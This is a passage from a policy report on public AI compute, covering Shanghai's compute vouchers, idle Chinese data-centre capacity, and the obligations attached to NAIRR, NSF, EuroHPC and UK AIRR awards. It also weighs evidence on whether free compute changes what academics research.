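1. It rents AI chips from a company it has no ties to. The voucher does not cover storage or networking.
2. It logs every job, with the type and number of chips and the start and end times to the second.
3. It applies in one of four rounds a year, with contracts, invoices, bank records and an auditor's report.
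4. District officials check the application and pass it to the city for review. Reviewers can ask to see the log entry behind any job.
5. The city pays the subsidy, and can demand it back if a later inspection finds a breach of the rules.

The sample form in the notice describes a firm that rented 128 A800 chips, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, for 90 days. That is about 276,000 GPU-hours, of which the firm used 88%. The notice gives no price, but at an illustrative 10 yuan per GPU-hour the rent would be about 2.8 million yuan. At the 30% rate in the 2025 measures, the city would repay about 830,000 yuan, or about 730,000 if it counted only the hours used.

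Those chips could run the pathogen-filtering experiment one and a half times. Renting enough computing for one run would cost a safety group about 1.8 million yuan. Even with a 30% voucher, the group would have to cover almost 1.3 million yuan (about $190,000) itself, and it would have to pay the full rent before claiming anything back.

### Chip controls and domestic chips

American export controls have prevented Chinese buyers from legally buying Nvidia's best chips since 2022. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that this is why the plan emphasizes efficiency. The state can do little more to speed up the development of advanced chips, but it can use the chips it has more efficiently.

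The government has also used its own spending to create demand for domestic chips. In late 2025 it told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today. Centres that were less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. Shanghai aims for domestically controlled systems to make up more than 70% of its AI computing by 2027, according to 上海市经济信息化委's *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027年）* (2025).

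Vouchers leave users more choice. Beijing encourages suppliers to use domestic chips and software, but Shanghai's sample forms for 2026 list Nvidia's A100, A800 and H100 alongside Huawei's Ascend 910B. So a firm can apparently get public money for time on chips that a new state-funded data centre could not install.

Domestic chips are scarce, and many are hard to use. *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), estimates that China's main chipmaker can produce about 2.6 million AI chips a year, while demand exceeds 4.2 million. Researchers also have to adapt code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Another Huxiu article, *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), argues that most domestic chips can run AI models but lack the mature tools that make Nvidia's chips efficient to work with.

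### How much capacity is idle

Officials and outside analysts give very different figures for how much of China's computing capacity is in use, partly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 71.4% | Rack space that holds equipment, in all kinds of data centre, June 2026 | Industry ministry |
| 36.8% | AI chip-hours used as a share of those supplied, 2025 | CAICT, a state-backed research institute |
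| About 30% | Average use of AI data centres | Research institute of Inspur, a server maker |
| Below 30% | Useful output of AI chips as a share of their rated speed | A manager at Tencent Cloud |
| 20–30% | Use of some data centres, 2025 | Reuters |

The ministry's figure shows that equipment fills most of the racks, but not whether anyone is using it. CAICT's figure is closer to what a funder would want to know, because it compares the 3.8 billion chip-hours supplied with the 1.4 billion used. But only about 434,000 chips could supply that many hours in a year. If those were all of China's AI chips, each would have needed almost twice the peak speed of an H100 to account for the national capacity in mid-2025. The count evidently leaves out a large part of the country's chips, perhaps those that big companies run for themselves, so it can't show that 63% of all China's AI computing is idle.

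The Tencent manager's figure is easily misread too. 虎嗅网's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) describes it as 70% of computing power going to waste. The manager multiplied two averages, the share of their possible load that chips carry (about half) and the share of their potential efficiency at which they run (about 60%), to get about 30%. Even a busy cluster can have a result that low on this kind of measure, and 30% is within Epoch AI's typical range for large training runs.

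Some reports put idle capacity as high as 80%. TechRadar cites an MIT Technology Review article that attributes this figure to Chinese publications and applies it to new AI capacity. JPMorgan used a similar figure for data centres in general, many of which have nothing to do with AI, as 虎嗅网 points out.

There is stronger evidence of a mismatch between supply and demand in the west. Western regions have 32.6% of China's AI computing capacity but only about 11% of the demand, according to market estimates in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026). Builders expected customers to train large models, but many firms now want to run existing ones, and their users notice delays. A signal from some regions takes up to 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, but some services need it to arrive within 5 milliseconds.

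Location is only part of the explanation, because the western cities of Ulanqab and Qingyang have attracted DeepSeek, ByteDance and other large AI companies. The type of chip also matters. 郭 reports that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are full, while most with lesser-known brands are idle. Local officials also had a reason to build centres without customers, since their superiors judged them on investment, racks and petaFLOPS.

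Idle chips in western China could suit safety researchers who need to train many models, because a delay of 100 milliseconds makes no difference to an experiment that takes a month. The researchers would need help with the software, however. 经济日报's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, describes a centre whose staff didn't understand its chips' software. Use stayed low until the manufacturer's engineers came to tune the system, and then rose above 80%.

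### What officials did in 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025 the central government ordered a survey of the country's computing capacity. Data centres in Shanghai had to report how full their racks were, how many chips they had and what share were domestic, according to 上海市经济信息化委's *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025). Developing Telecoms, citing Reuters, reports that more than 100 projects had already collapsed in 2024 because they were not financially viable.

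By July 2025 officials were planning a state-run cloud service to sell surplus computing, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). BTW Media adds that the state planning agency set minimum levels of use and barred local governments from investing in small projects.

In 2026 the agency also tightened the rules for new large centres, and the industry ministry turned its attention to small firms. *China explores 'token banks' for SMEs* (Cheng, 2026) describes trials of "computing power banks", in which a company deposits idle computing time and withdraws it later, and "supermarkets" that sell pooled time on demand. The ministry wants a cheap, widely available service by the end of 2028.

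Despite these measures, AI computing capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026. It is too early to tell whether they reduced waste. The 36.8% figure, which commentators were still citing in November 2026, describes 2025. 经济日报 recommends vouchers for users instead of subsidies for builders, so that demand would show which centres are worth keeping.

### The state laboratories

Pengcheng Laboratory helps run the national computing network and also uses computers for research. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI are mainly users. Both are government-backed non-profit institutes that train their own models, and they have released some of these models with open weights.

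The amount of computing power these two institutes get is harder to establish. Shanghai offers new AI research institutes up to 500 million yuan over three to five years if a leading scientist heads them. If an institute spent all of that renting A800s at 10 yuan an hour, it would get about 17 million H100-equivalent GPU-hours, roughly a third of what Isambard-AI supplies in a year. But neither the city's 2025 measures nor its 2026 voucher notice gives a computing budget for the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The vouchers cover only rented machines, so they would not help a laboratory that uses its own.

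In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing academy on the Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology, including chips.

### Whom the vouchers reach

Most vouchers go to companies, and several schemes favour small ones. Universities and research institutes can apply in some places, including Jiangxi (江西省) and, according to *三张补贴券为AI研发“精准加油”* (许, 2026), Jiangsu. In Beijing's city-wide scheme, universities can act as suppliers, renting computing time to firms.

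The two Hangzhou start-ups that 孟 and colleagues interviewed show how hard it is to judge what the subsidies add. One makes AI videos and spends almost 90% of its operating costs on computing, so a 60% subsidy lets it try far more ideas. But it was already operating in Shanghai before it moved to Hangzhou in August 2026, and its co-founder praised the district's computing support over that of other cities. The other start-up writes bids for contracts and already had positive cash flow when it received its first credit, of just over 20,000 yuan.

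Local governments want to attract companies as much as they want to support research. Zhangjiang, a technology district in Shanghai, gives vouchers only to firms that are registered, based and taxed inside its "AI town", according to 上海市张江科学城建设管理办公室's *关于2026年第2季度张江AI创新小镇“算力券”“模型券”“语料券”专项政策受理工作的通知* (2026).

The priorities for Shanghai's compute vouchers include self-driving cars, robots, AI for science, finance and health care, but safety is not a stated purpose. A safety team that trains models might still qualify as a developer. At the national level, "security" was one of six themes in a 2025 industry ministry competition for computing technology, but it meant tools such as maintenance robots to keep data centres running, according to the translation in CSET's *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025).

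Shanghai does fund AI safety under a separate heading. Its 2025 measures offer up to 20 million yuan each to shared industry platforms, including ones for frontier AI safety governance and for testing. A platform that used the full grant to rent A800s at 10 yuan an hour could run about 11 experiments the size of the pathogen-filtering study. The city pays at most half of a project's cost, so a platform receiving the full grant would have to raise at least 20 million yuan elsewhere.

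## What recipients must agree to

Recipients take on duties once a programme has chosen them. Shanghai's voucher rules are mostly for checking that a firm rented the chips it claims for, while NAIRR's terms mostly cover what researchers do with their results. These duties affect who can see and use the results and what the funder can do if a recipient breaks the rules, but very few affect which subject a team studies.

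American academics often work under two sets of terms, because NAIRR supplies computing time but no money and most teams also need a grant. NSF's *Grant General Conditions (GC-1)* (2026) sets 61 numbered conditions for research grants. These don't apply to fellowships or to cooperative agreements, the type of award NSF planned for NAIRR's operations centre.

The table compares the duties attached to five kinds of award. "None listed" means the published call, summary or claim procedure mentions no such duty, though the agreement a recipient signs may add one.

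| | NAIRR allocation | NSF research grant | AIRR (Sovereign AI call, 2025) | EuroHPC AI factories | Shanghai voucher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publication** | Make results public | Make papers free to download on publication | None listed | Acknowledge the resource and help with dissemination events | None listed |
| **Ownership of results** | Arrange commercial rights with the computing supplier | Recipient owns them; government gets a free licence | None listed | None listed | None listed |
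| **Release of models or data** | Release all products "to the extent possible" | Share data; NSF encourages sharing software | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| **Reporting** | Two short updates and a three-page final report | Annual, final and public reports | None listed | Report at the end | Job logs, financial records and an auditor's report |
| **Ethics or risk review** | None listed | Rules for human subjects, animals and dangerous biology | None listed | None listed | None listed |
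| **Security and nationality** | Work through a US-based organisation; a few machines have citizenship rules | Disclose foreign funding; no part in "malign" foreign recruitment programmes | Stay in the UK during the project | Be established in an eligible country | Some districts require local registration |
| **Money or equity owed** | None listed | No royalties to NSF; repayment for some breaches | None listed | None; access is free | Pay the rest of the bill; repay the subsidy after a breach |

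### Publishing results and releasing models

NAIRR has the strongest openness rule of the five. Columbia University's guide for its researchers, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, repeats the pilot's requirement that "all project results must be open and publishable". Teams should also release anything else they produce "to the extent possible". This makes NAIRR unattractive to a company that wants to keep its methods secret, but the rule applies equally to a safety project and a project to build a better coding assistant.

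The rule can be awkward for safety research. Suppose a NAIRR team runs the pathogen-filtering experiment described earlier. Releasing all ten models would make the result easier to check, but the ones trained on unfiltered text are the most likely to help someone misuse a pathogen. The phrase "to the extent possible" gives the team some room to withhold those models, but neither Columbia's guide nor the NAIRR Pilot's instructions for its first call explain whether danger to the public is a good enough reason.

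NSF's grant conditions leave a similar gap. NSF expects researchers to share data and "other supporting materials" at little or no charge, but only encourages them to share software. Model weights could fall into either group. NSF allows exceptions to protect people's rights, the validity of results and investigators' legitimate interests, but doesn't list public danger as a reason. Researchers who think their results might need to be classified should tell NSF promptly, but that procedure is meant for government secrets and would fit few of the models a university might hesitate to publish.

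EuroHPC asks for much less. According to EuroHPC JU, users generally commit to acknowledging the computer in their papers, contributing to dissemination events and submitting a report when their allocation ends. A team can meet these terms whatever it studies, and can keep its model private unless the call adds a stricter rule. The acknowledgements still help anyone evaluating the programme find the resulting papers.

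### Who can use the results

Under an NSF grant, the recipient can own the copyright in what it produces, including software, and the government gets a permanent free licence for federal purposes. If a university team writes a program that tests models for deception, a federal agency can run it without paying, but an AI company would need the university's permission.

The government also has march-in rights, which let it force the licensing of patented inventions. One ground NSF lists for using them is to meet health or safety needs that the owner or its licensee is not reasonably satisfying. If a university patented a safety test and licensed it exclusively to one frontier lab, NSF could in principle use this ground to have the test licensed to others. The rights cover only inventions, so NSF couldn't use them to release a dataset or model weights that the university kept to itself.

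NAIRR's ownership rules depend partly on whose computer a team uses, so two projects could have different rights over similar inventions. The NAIRR Pilot told applicants who expected commercially valuable results to deal directly with suppliers that could accommodate them.

### What funders learn from reports

A funder can learn from reports what its compute achieved, but only if it asks the right questions. According to Columbia's guide, NAIRR teams submit only two or three paragraphs after one month and six months, and three pages at the end. Shanghai's job logs are far more detailed. The city can use them to check that a firm used the chips, but not whether the GPU-hours the city paid for produced anything useful.

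NSF's paperwork could help answer the harder question of additionality. Lead researchers must report changes in their other sources of support each year. If their organisation discovers that they left something out of the original proposal, it has 30 days to tell NSF, giving the value of any in-kind contribution, such as free computing time, and describing any overlap with the grant. NSF may therefore already hold some evidence about which teams had other chips available, though not about offers they turned down.

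One NSF requirement does affect what teams study. They need written approval before they change a project's objectives or scope. If a group studying how models store facts found signs of deception, it might have to ask before investigating them. The requirement stops researchers from winning money for safety and spending it on something else, but it also slows teams that change direction for good reasons.

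### Nationality and location

Most of these programmes put more weight on where people work than on their citizenship. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains that every NAIRR user must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States. Applicants may still have to give team members' citizenship, because some federal laboratories restrict access.

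Britain's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* likewise required researchers to be in the UK throughout their project. By contrast, for the EU's share of supercomputers acquired before 2020, EuroHPC JU accepts applicants from many countries, including the UK, Israel, Tunisia, Türkiye and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

These limits complicate international safety projects. If teams in California and Bristol wanted to run a joint experiment, the British members could not use NAIRR from their own university, and the Americans would have to move to Britain to qualify for a call like the Sovereign AI one. The teams would probably need two allocations, with different deadlines and chips.

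NSF also checks for foreign influence. Lead researchers must certify every year that they don't belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". Universities must report support worth $50,000 or more from any source associated with a "country of concern". These checks may discourage some collaborations with Chinese safety researchers, even where both governments would benefit from the results.

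### Free compute, subsidies and shares

A required report takes a start-up a few days to write. If the start-up must give the funder shares, it loses part of its future value, and the funder gains a reason to care how the company performs.

Suppose a government gives a start-up 500,000 GPU-hours, worth £1 million at an illustrative £2 an hour. In return it takes 5% of the company, which is valued at £20 million. If the company issues no new shares and later sells for £100 million, the government receives £5 million. If the government instead took a right to invest, it would own nothing at first, but it could pay for shares when the company next raised money.

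Both arrangements reward the funder for choosing firms that will grow, though neither determines what the company studies. A start-up selling safety tests to AI developers could do well under such a scheme, but a group that wanted to give its tests away could not offer investors much. The company and the government would also both have a financial interest in keeping valuable results secret.

Britain's Sovereign AI Unit offers investment and computing time as separate kinds of support through its fund, so a company that takes only computing time does not necessarily have to give the government shares. The unit's 2025 call for academic researchers did not mention shares or a right to invest. If the government acquires shares in AI developers, it will own part of companies whose models its AI Security Institute may need to test, and the institute's findings could reduce the value of those shares.

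### Terms set by donor companies

A team using a company's donated credits or models must also follow that company's rules. The NAIRR Pilot leaves privacy and security to each supplier, so the protection of a team's data depends on which supplier the team uses. If demand for a machine exceeds supply, NAIRR may move a project to another machine, whose supplier may have different terms. NAIRR asks applicants with sensitive data or export-controlled code to state those restrictions in their proposals.

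Dahan and colleagues describe NAIRR's "Deep Partnerships", in which companies work more closely with selected research teams. Expectations, length and deadlines vary by partnership. A partnership could give a safety team engineering help and access it couldn't get elsewhere, but the company would know a great deal about the work before publication.

Microsoft's page on its contribution to the pilot repeats NAIRR's eligibility rules and encourages applications from rural areas and institutions that serve minority students. Safety researchers also need to check a company's terms on usage and publication. If the usage rules forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, a team needs written permission to test them. The team also needs to know whether the company can delay or veto its paper. NAIRR's openness rule should help prevent a veto, since it requires that all results be publishable.

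Even if NAIRR hides a team's proposal from private partners, the pilot later publishes the name, title and abstract of every project it supports. A company could therefore learn from NAIRR's website that the team plans to look for flaws in its open-weight model. The company couldn't stop the experiment on a public computer, but it could prepare a response or fix the flaw before the team measured it.

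### How American grant terms changed in 2025 and 2026

NAIRR pays no salaries, so its users still depend on grants and are affected when the terms of those grants change. The most important changes concern how easily an agency can end a grant. NSF's current conditions allow it to terminate an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", even if the researchers have done everything they promised. The researchers have 30 days to request a review, and the termination stays in force while NSF considers the request.

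Other agencies have adopted similar language. NIH's *Updated Terms and Conditions of Award* (2025) applies the same federal termination rule to all new awards from October 2025. NASA strengthened its powers in January 2026 and can now end some awards because they no longer advance the national interest, according to the University of Maine's *NASA Updates Grant & Cooperative Agreement Terms and Conditions (GCAT)*.

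Such a clause could influence what people study more than any reporting duty does. A researcher choosing between two three-year projects has a reason to avoid one that might fall out of favour halfway through. It is hard to know how many have done so, because a project that nobody proposes leaves no record. Even the record of cancelled projects is incomplete. Grant Witness (2026), which tracks disrupted research grants, found 19 new NSF terminations in April and May 2026. It also notes that NSF hadn't updated its public list since June 2025 and that suspensions don't appear in public grant records.

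New terms can also apply to projects already under way. NSF issued versions of its conditions in May and July 2026, and both apply when it adds money to an existing grant. A team may therefore start work under one set of terms and have to accept another to get its next payment.

For awards from 22 January 2026, researchers must deposit a paper in NSF's public archive when it is published, according to the University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update (NSF PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 2)*. Previously, they could keep it behind a journal's paywall for 12 months. AI research changes a lot in a year, so the stricter rule could make a real difference for safety papers that aren't already online.

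NSF has drafted further changes that would send funding recommendations through senior leaders and let it replace a project's lead researcher or cut its budget, including when priorities change (Cobb, 2026, *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*). One part of the draft bans spending grant money on publication costs, while another still lists journal charges as allowable. R&D World warns that a ban would hurt researchers whose universities have no agreements with publishers. They could still meet NSF's current access rule by depositing the accepted manuscript instead of the journal's version. The rules were still a draft on 10 September, when *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance* (Neely, 2026) reported on the response from a federation of biology societies.

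### Does anyone have to test a model before releasing it?

None of NSF's 61 conditions requires a safety evaluation before a grant holder releases an AI model. NAIRR's instructions for its first call, EuroHPC's summary of users' duties and the Sovereign AI call don't mention one either. An individual agreement could still require one. At NSF, special conditions in an award notice override the general ones, so the agency could require an evaluation from one risky project without changing the rules for everyone else.

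NSF already does something like this in biology. It won't fund work that creates, transfers or uses enhanced pandemic pathogens except in special circumstances, where the potential benefits far outweigh the risks. For the rare project that qualifies:

1. The institution must have a standing committee to review the research.
2. NSF adds special conditions to the award.
3. The researchers write a plan to reduce the risks, which both the committee and NSF must approve.
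4. The institution keeps records of the review and the safety measures for three years after the project ends.

The condition covers experiments with biological agents, so it would not normally apply to a team that trains a language model on papers about such agents. The draft rules would replace the current policy with one on "dangerous gain of function", which is also about biology.

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's evaluation duties on general-purpose models, so EuroHPC doesn't have to. But the Act's threshold for systemic risk is too high to cover most models trained on public allocations. A British team that used the largest award in the 2026 open call on a single model would reach only a fifth of that threshold. A small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a much larger general one, but it would fall below the threshold.

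If a programme required a test, someone would have to judge the results. NAIRR's reviewers assess requests for computing time, and an NSF programme officer may have no experience of testing models for dangerous capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute has that experience, but its guaranteed share of AIRR gives it no authority over what other users release.

The funder's penalties would also have to take effect in time. A computing centre can cut off a user's access, but a team that has finished training no longer needs it. NSF can withhold further payments, end a grant or report a recipient in a federal database that other agencies check. It can take back all the money for some breaches, such as a university running programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. Such penalties might make a university more careful with its next model, but they would not recover weights that people had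 already downloaded.

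## Whether public compute changes what researchers study

The conditions attached to public compute seldom restrict what researchers can study, so a programme can change their choice of subject mainly by making some experiments affordable. Taufer and colleagues expect this effect to be large. They argue that a few companies hold most of AI's resources, so research concentrates on those companies' problems, and that people might not realise which ideas had been lost. If they are right, public compute would widen the range of questions researchers study.

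There is a good deal of evidence that academics do less of the research that needs the most compute, but almost none on whether they do more of it when a government supplies the chips.

### How a shortage of compute could narrow research

An academic with four GPUs can study language models by training a small one, downloading open weights or working with a company. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, notes that some researchers get access to clusters at Google, Meta and Nvidia through collaborations and internships, but can't always publish or share the results. Researchers can also pay to send questions to a company's closed model, but they can't examine its internals, which rules out much interpretability research.

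Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, found that academic laboratories' share of large-scale models fell from around 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% by the early 2020s. They counted a model as large-scale if it was in the quarter of notable models that used the most compute for their time. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, industry working alone built 16 and academic institutions working alone built one.

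Besiroglu and colleagues tested whether the subjects of papers had also shifted. They counted words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in abstracts from 2012 to 2021, across 25 large subfields of machine learning with about 1.2 million publications. A 10% rise in such words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written only by academics. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%.

This is weak evidence that academics changed what they study. The word list also includes "size", "days" and "engineering", which appear in many papers that need little compute. The academic share of papers on a topic can also fall without any academics leaving it. If academics keep publishing 100 papers a year while companies go from 25 to 100, the academic share drops from 80% to 50%.

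Research on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, shows more directly that researchers study what they have access to. The number of papers on BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. That count includes papers by authors outside academia.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) argued in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that industry was gaining control over AI's future, and Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out. Compute is only part of industry's advantage. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, which cites their work, lists data and skilled people alongside computing power as inputs in which companies lead. Taufer and colleagues report that 71% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011. Free GPU-hours at their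 old universities won't change what these researchers study, because people who join a company usually work on that company's questions.

### Free GPUs could also narrow research

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research*, studied AI papers in a large online archive, using software that infers a paper's subjects from its words. They found that the variety of subjects had stopped growing. Research involving companies was less varied than academic research and more influential. *Who is leading in AI* (2023) reports their finding that this research received about twice as many citations. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn patterns from large datasets, and did less work on ethics, social effects and uses such as health care.

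Klinger and colleagues see a shortage of chips as only part of the explanation. Many of the ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but the method took off in the 2010s, partly because GPUs, developed for video games, happened to suit it. Its success attracted investment in more data and better hardware for the same method. Individual researchers then had good reasons to use it too, even if the field would have gained from continuing to work on alternatives.

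Public compute could add to this pull, because free GPU time makes deep learning cheaper but does little for someone working on symbolic logic, who hardly needs GPUs. So a programme might widen the range of questions people ask about neural networks while drawing researchers away from other ways of building AI. A funder concerned with the dangers of today's models may accept that, since those models are neural networks, but one hoping for a fundamentally safer design should be more worried and would probably do better to fund salaries instead of compute.

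### What newer studies add

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which industry produced 87 and academia one. Academia still wrote 68.1% of the 2024 AI publications with known affiliations, while industry wrote 11.5%.

The same report offers some evidence against the idea that companies increasingly set the research agenda. Among each year's 100 most-cited AI papers, the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Academic work may have become more influential, or companies may be publishing less of their best work. The report's finding that the leading companies now disclose less about how they train their models fits the second explanation.

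*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 6,500 papers on foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and includes a survey of 229 lead authors. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, and usage did not differ significantly between broad subjects, including security and efforts to explain models' reasoning. Only papers on pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, used clearly more GPUs. These made up 13.3% of the papers, while 48.7% were about running finished models.

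*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) did find differences between topics in 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. Papers on AI agents, code-writing models and language modelling reported more powerful hardware than papers on grammar or sentiment analysis. Papers with industry authors also reported more powerful hardware, even after the team allowed for year, conference and topic. The two studies are compatible because Hao and colleagues put 86.4% of their papers into a single category, natural language processing, which Chen and colleagues divided into 29 topics.

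In 2025 the median paper in Chen and colleagues' data reported hardware with a peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, nearly 14 times the 2020 figure. Four A100s supply that speed, and a typical respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues also reported being able to use four GPUs. Most questions in the field may need only four GPUs, or researchers may be picking questions that fit on four. Published papers would look the same in either case, because researchers don't publish experiments they gave up for lack of chips.

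The data are also incomplete. Only 38.5% of the papers in Chen and colleagues' study gave both the type and number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues could compare 140 papers with their authors' own accounts, and in 46% of cases the authors had used more GPUs than the paper indicated. Some had run experiments that they left out of the paper.

More computing power brings academics only a small gain in citations. In Chen and colleagues' adjusted results, reporting ten times the computing power was associated with a citation ranking 3.5 percentage points higher among papers on the same topic from the same year. A researcher who mainly wants citations therefore has little reason to change topics just to use a bigger machine.

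### What public machines run

The subjects of funded projects would show whether researchers use public machines for different work than private ones. NAIRR publishes the title and abstract of every project it supports, but nobody appears to have published a reliable breakdown into AI for science, applied AI, AI methods and safety. The Department of Energy's announcement of the first 35 projects mentions deepfake detection, AI safety and medical diagnosis but doesn't give the number of projects in each. The British evaluation counted projects by type of institution, not by subject. EuroHPC could make a similar analysis possible if it published its users' reports with the GPU-hours.

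Calculating these shares requires sorting the projects by their main purpose. The sorting rules below follow the earlier definition of safety research.

| Category | Main purpose of the project | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| AI for science | Answer a question in another science | A protein model that needed a new training method |
| Applied AI | Build a tool for use outside research | A deepfake detector, which might also count as safety |
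| AI methods | Make models work better, or explain why they work | A study of how models improve with scale |
| Safety research | Make AI less likely to cause serious harm | An interpretability tool designed for biologists |

Borderline projects could change the result a lot. If seven of 35 projects were plainly about safety and another seven, on subjects such as deepfakes and privacy, were borderline, safety's share could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. Two people should therefore classify the same projects separately and publish how often they disagreed. Chen and colleagues did this with 120 papers when they recorded GPU use, and checked a language model against 400 hand-labelled papers before using it on the rest.

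The shares should be measured in GPU-hours as well as projects. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes ten days on one university's GPU cluster, with 150 users from 12 departments. Mechanical engineers submitted about 3% of the jobs but reserved 11.6% of the GPU time. The chemistry department and the chemical and biological engineering department together reserved 61%, and computer science reserved only 4.9%.

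That cluster shows what can happen on a general-purpose machine, where researchers from many sciences compete for the same chips, but it may not be typical. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found that AI and machine learning dominated GPU use at most of the institutions it covered. Both descriptions could fit the same machine, because a chemist who trains a neural network to predict reactions counts as chemistry in the first and as AI in the second. Neither label shows how much safety research is being done. National AI programmes such as NAIRR and AIRR also choose projects differently from a university cluster, so these percentages can't be used to estimate theirs.

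NAIRR's 2024 list of priorities, which Columbia University reproduces, and those in Britain's 2026 open call suggest that applied work and AI for science have a large share of public compute. But a list of priorities shows what a funder invited, not who applied or how many compute hours they received.

### Would free compute move anyone to a new subject?

An open call probably attracts people who already know what they want to study. Since NAIRR doesn't pay for the research itself, another funder has usually approved the subject before NAIRR sees the proposal. That funder has more influence over priorities than the supplier of the chips. Allen and Taufer report that the share of proposals NSF funded fell from 26% to 19% in fiscal 2025. They warn that when promotion depends on winning grants, academics may study what can get funded instead of what they think is most important.

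Redirecting scientists is also expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how researchers responded when the National Institutes of Health offered money for work on specified subjects. He found that getting a scientist to change direction even slightly took substantial expected funding. A scientist who changes subjects has to learn new methods, find collaborators and give up some of the advantage of past work.

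A compute allocation is a weak incentive by comparison. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, 50,000 GPU-hours are worth $100,000, but the team can't use them to pay a student, and they are worth nothing to a researcher whose work doesn't need them. If it takes substantial funding to get scientists to change topics even slightly, free compute that isn't tied to a subject will mostly help them do more of what they were already doing.

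However, Myers studied medical research, and AI researchers seem to change subject more easily. Hao and colleagues found that foundation models were the subject of 2% of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 and almost 35% in 2024. Some of this increase may be relabelling, since the team identified papers by keywords in titles and abstracts. The shift is still very large, and a typical project used between one and eight GPUs throughout. Companies had released models that were interesting to study, and these papers used Meta's open-weight Llama most widely. The supply of models may therefore affect academics' priorities more than the supply of chips does.

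One reason to be less pessimistic about open calls is that some researchers already want to do compute-intensive work but lack the hardware. For example, public compute could let a team with only four A100s run the pathogen-filtering experiment. Such researchers can take up a kind of research they couldn't do before without changing subject.

If this is right, the effect should be largest where experiments need the most hardware. Recipients should do more work that involves training models from scratch, while their studies of finished models, which often fit on a few GPUs, should change much less. Besiroglu and colleagues want public compute to favour safety, interpretability and the scrutiny of large models because companies may do too little of this work. However, only some of it needs large machines.

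Only people who apply and are accepted can use public compute. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at R1 universities, the American universities with the most research activity, made up about 71% of users of the national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Many of them also had access to other machines. A researcher at a small college may have a good idea but nobody to help with the proposal or adapt the code. NAIRR has supported teams and educators in all 50 states, but that doesn't show how many of them were new to this kind of work.

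So the most likely effect of a general programme is larger experiments on subjects researchers had already chosen, plus some newcomers. That could still produce valuable safety research, but it would not necessarily raise safety's share of the total, because researchers in every other subject would get free compute too.

### The missing comparison with rejected applicants

No published study seems to compare what recipients of public AI compute went on to study with what rejected applicants did. NSF (2025) planned to evaluate the NAIRR pilot in fiscal 2026 using interviews, documents and descriptive statistics. The evaluation would cover one of three areas: safe, secure and trustworthy AI; health; or environment and infrastructure. It would ask either what lessons NSF could learn for the full NAIRR or what early results the pilot had produced. NSF doesn't mention comparing NAIRR's users with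 teams it turned down, though in the same plan it suggests a short survey of rejected applicants for a different programme, which gives undergraduates research experience.

Measuring the programme's effect requires a comparison group because the whole field is changing. Suppose the share of funded teams publishing safety research rose from 10% before their award to 18% afterwards, while the share among similar teams that narrowly missed an award rose from 10% to 15% over the same period. The programme would then account for only three of the funded teams' eight percentage points of growth. The other five would have happened anyway, perhaps because safety had become a more popular subject.

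Researchers would need four kinds of record to do this for a compute programme:

- the review scores of everyone who applied, including teams that received only part of their request
- each team's publications for a few years before and after the decision
- the GPU-hours that winners used, and any that rejected teams got elsewhere
- the projects that rejected teams shrank or abandoned

Data on abandoned projects would have to come from a survey, because such projects rarely result in a paper. These data would also be the best evidence on whether a shortage of compute determines which questions researchers ask.

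A small effect would be hard to detect even with perfect records. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting a difference between 15% and 18% takes about 2,400 teams in each group. NAIRR's first 900 or so teams and educators would be too few, especially as only some of them were near the cut-off. Detecting a difference between 15% and 25% would take about 250 teams in each group, which a national programme could reach over several years. A funder that expects a smaller change could instead measure the size of the experiments, which should change sooner than the choice of subject.

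## Whether publicly funded models are more open

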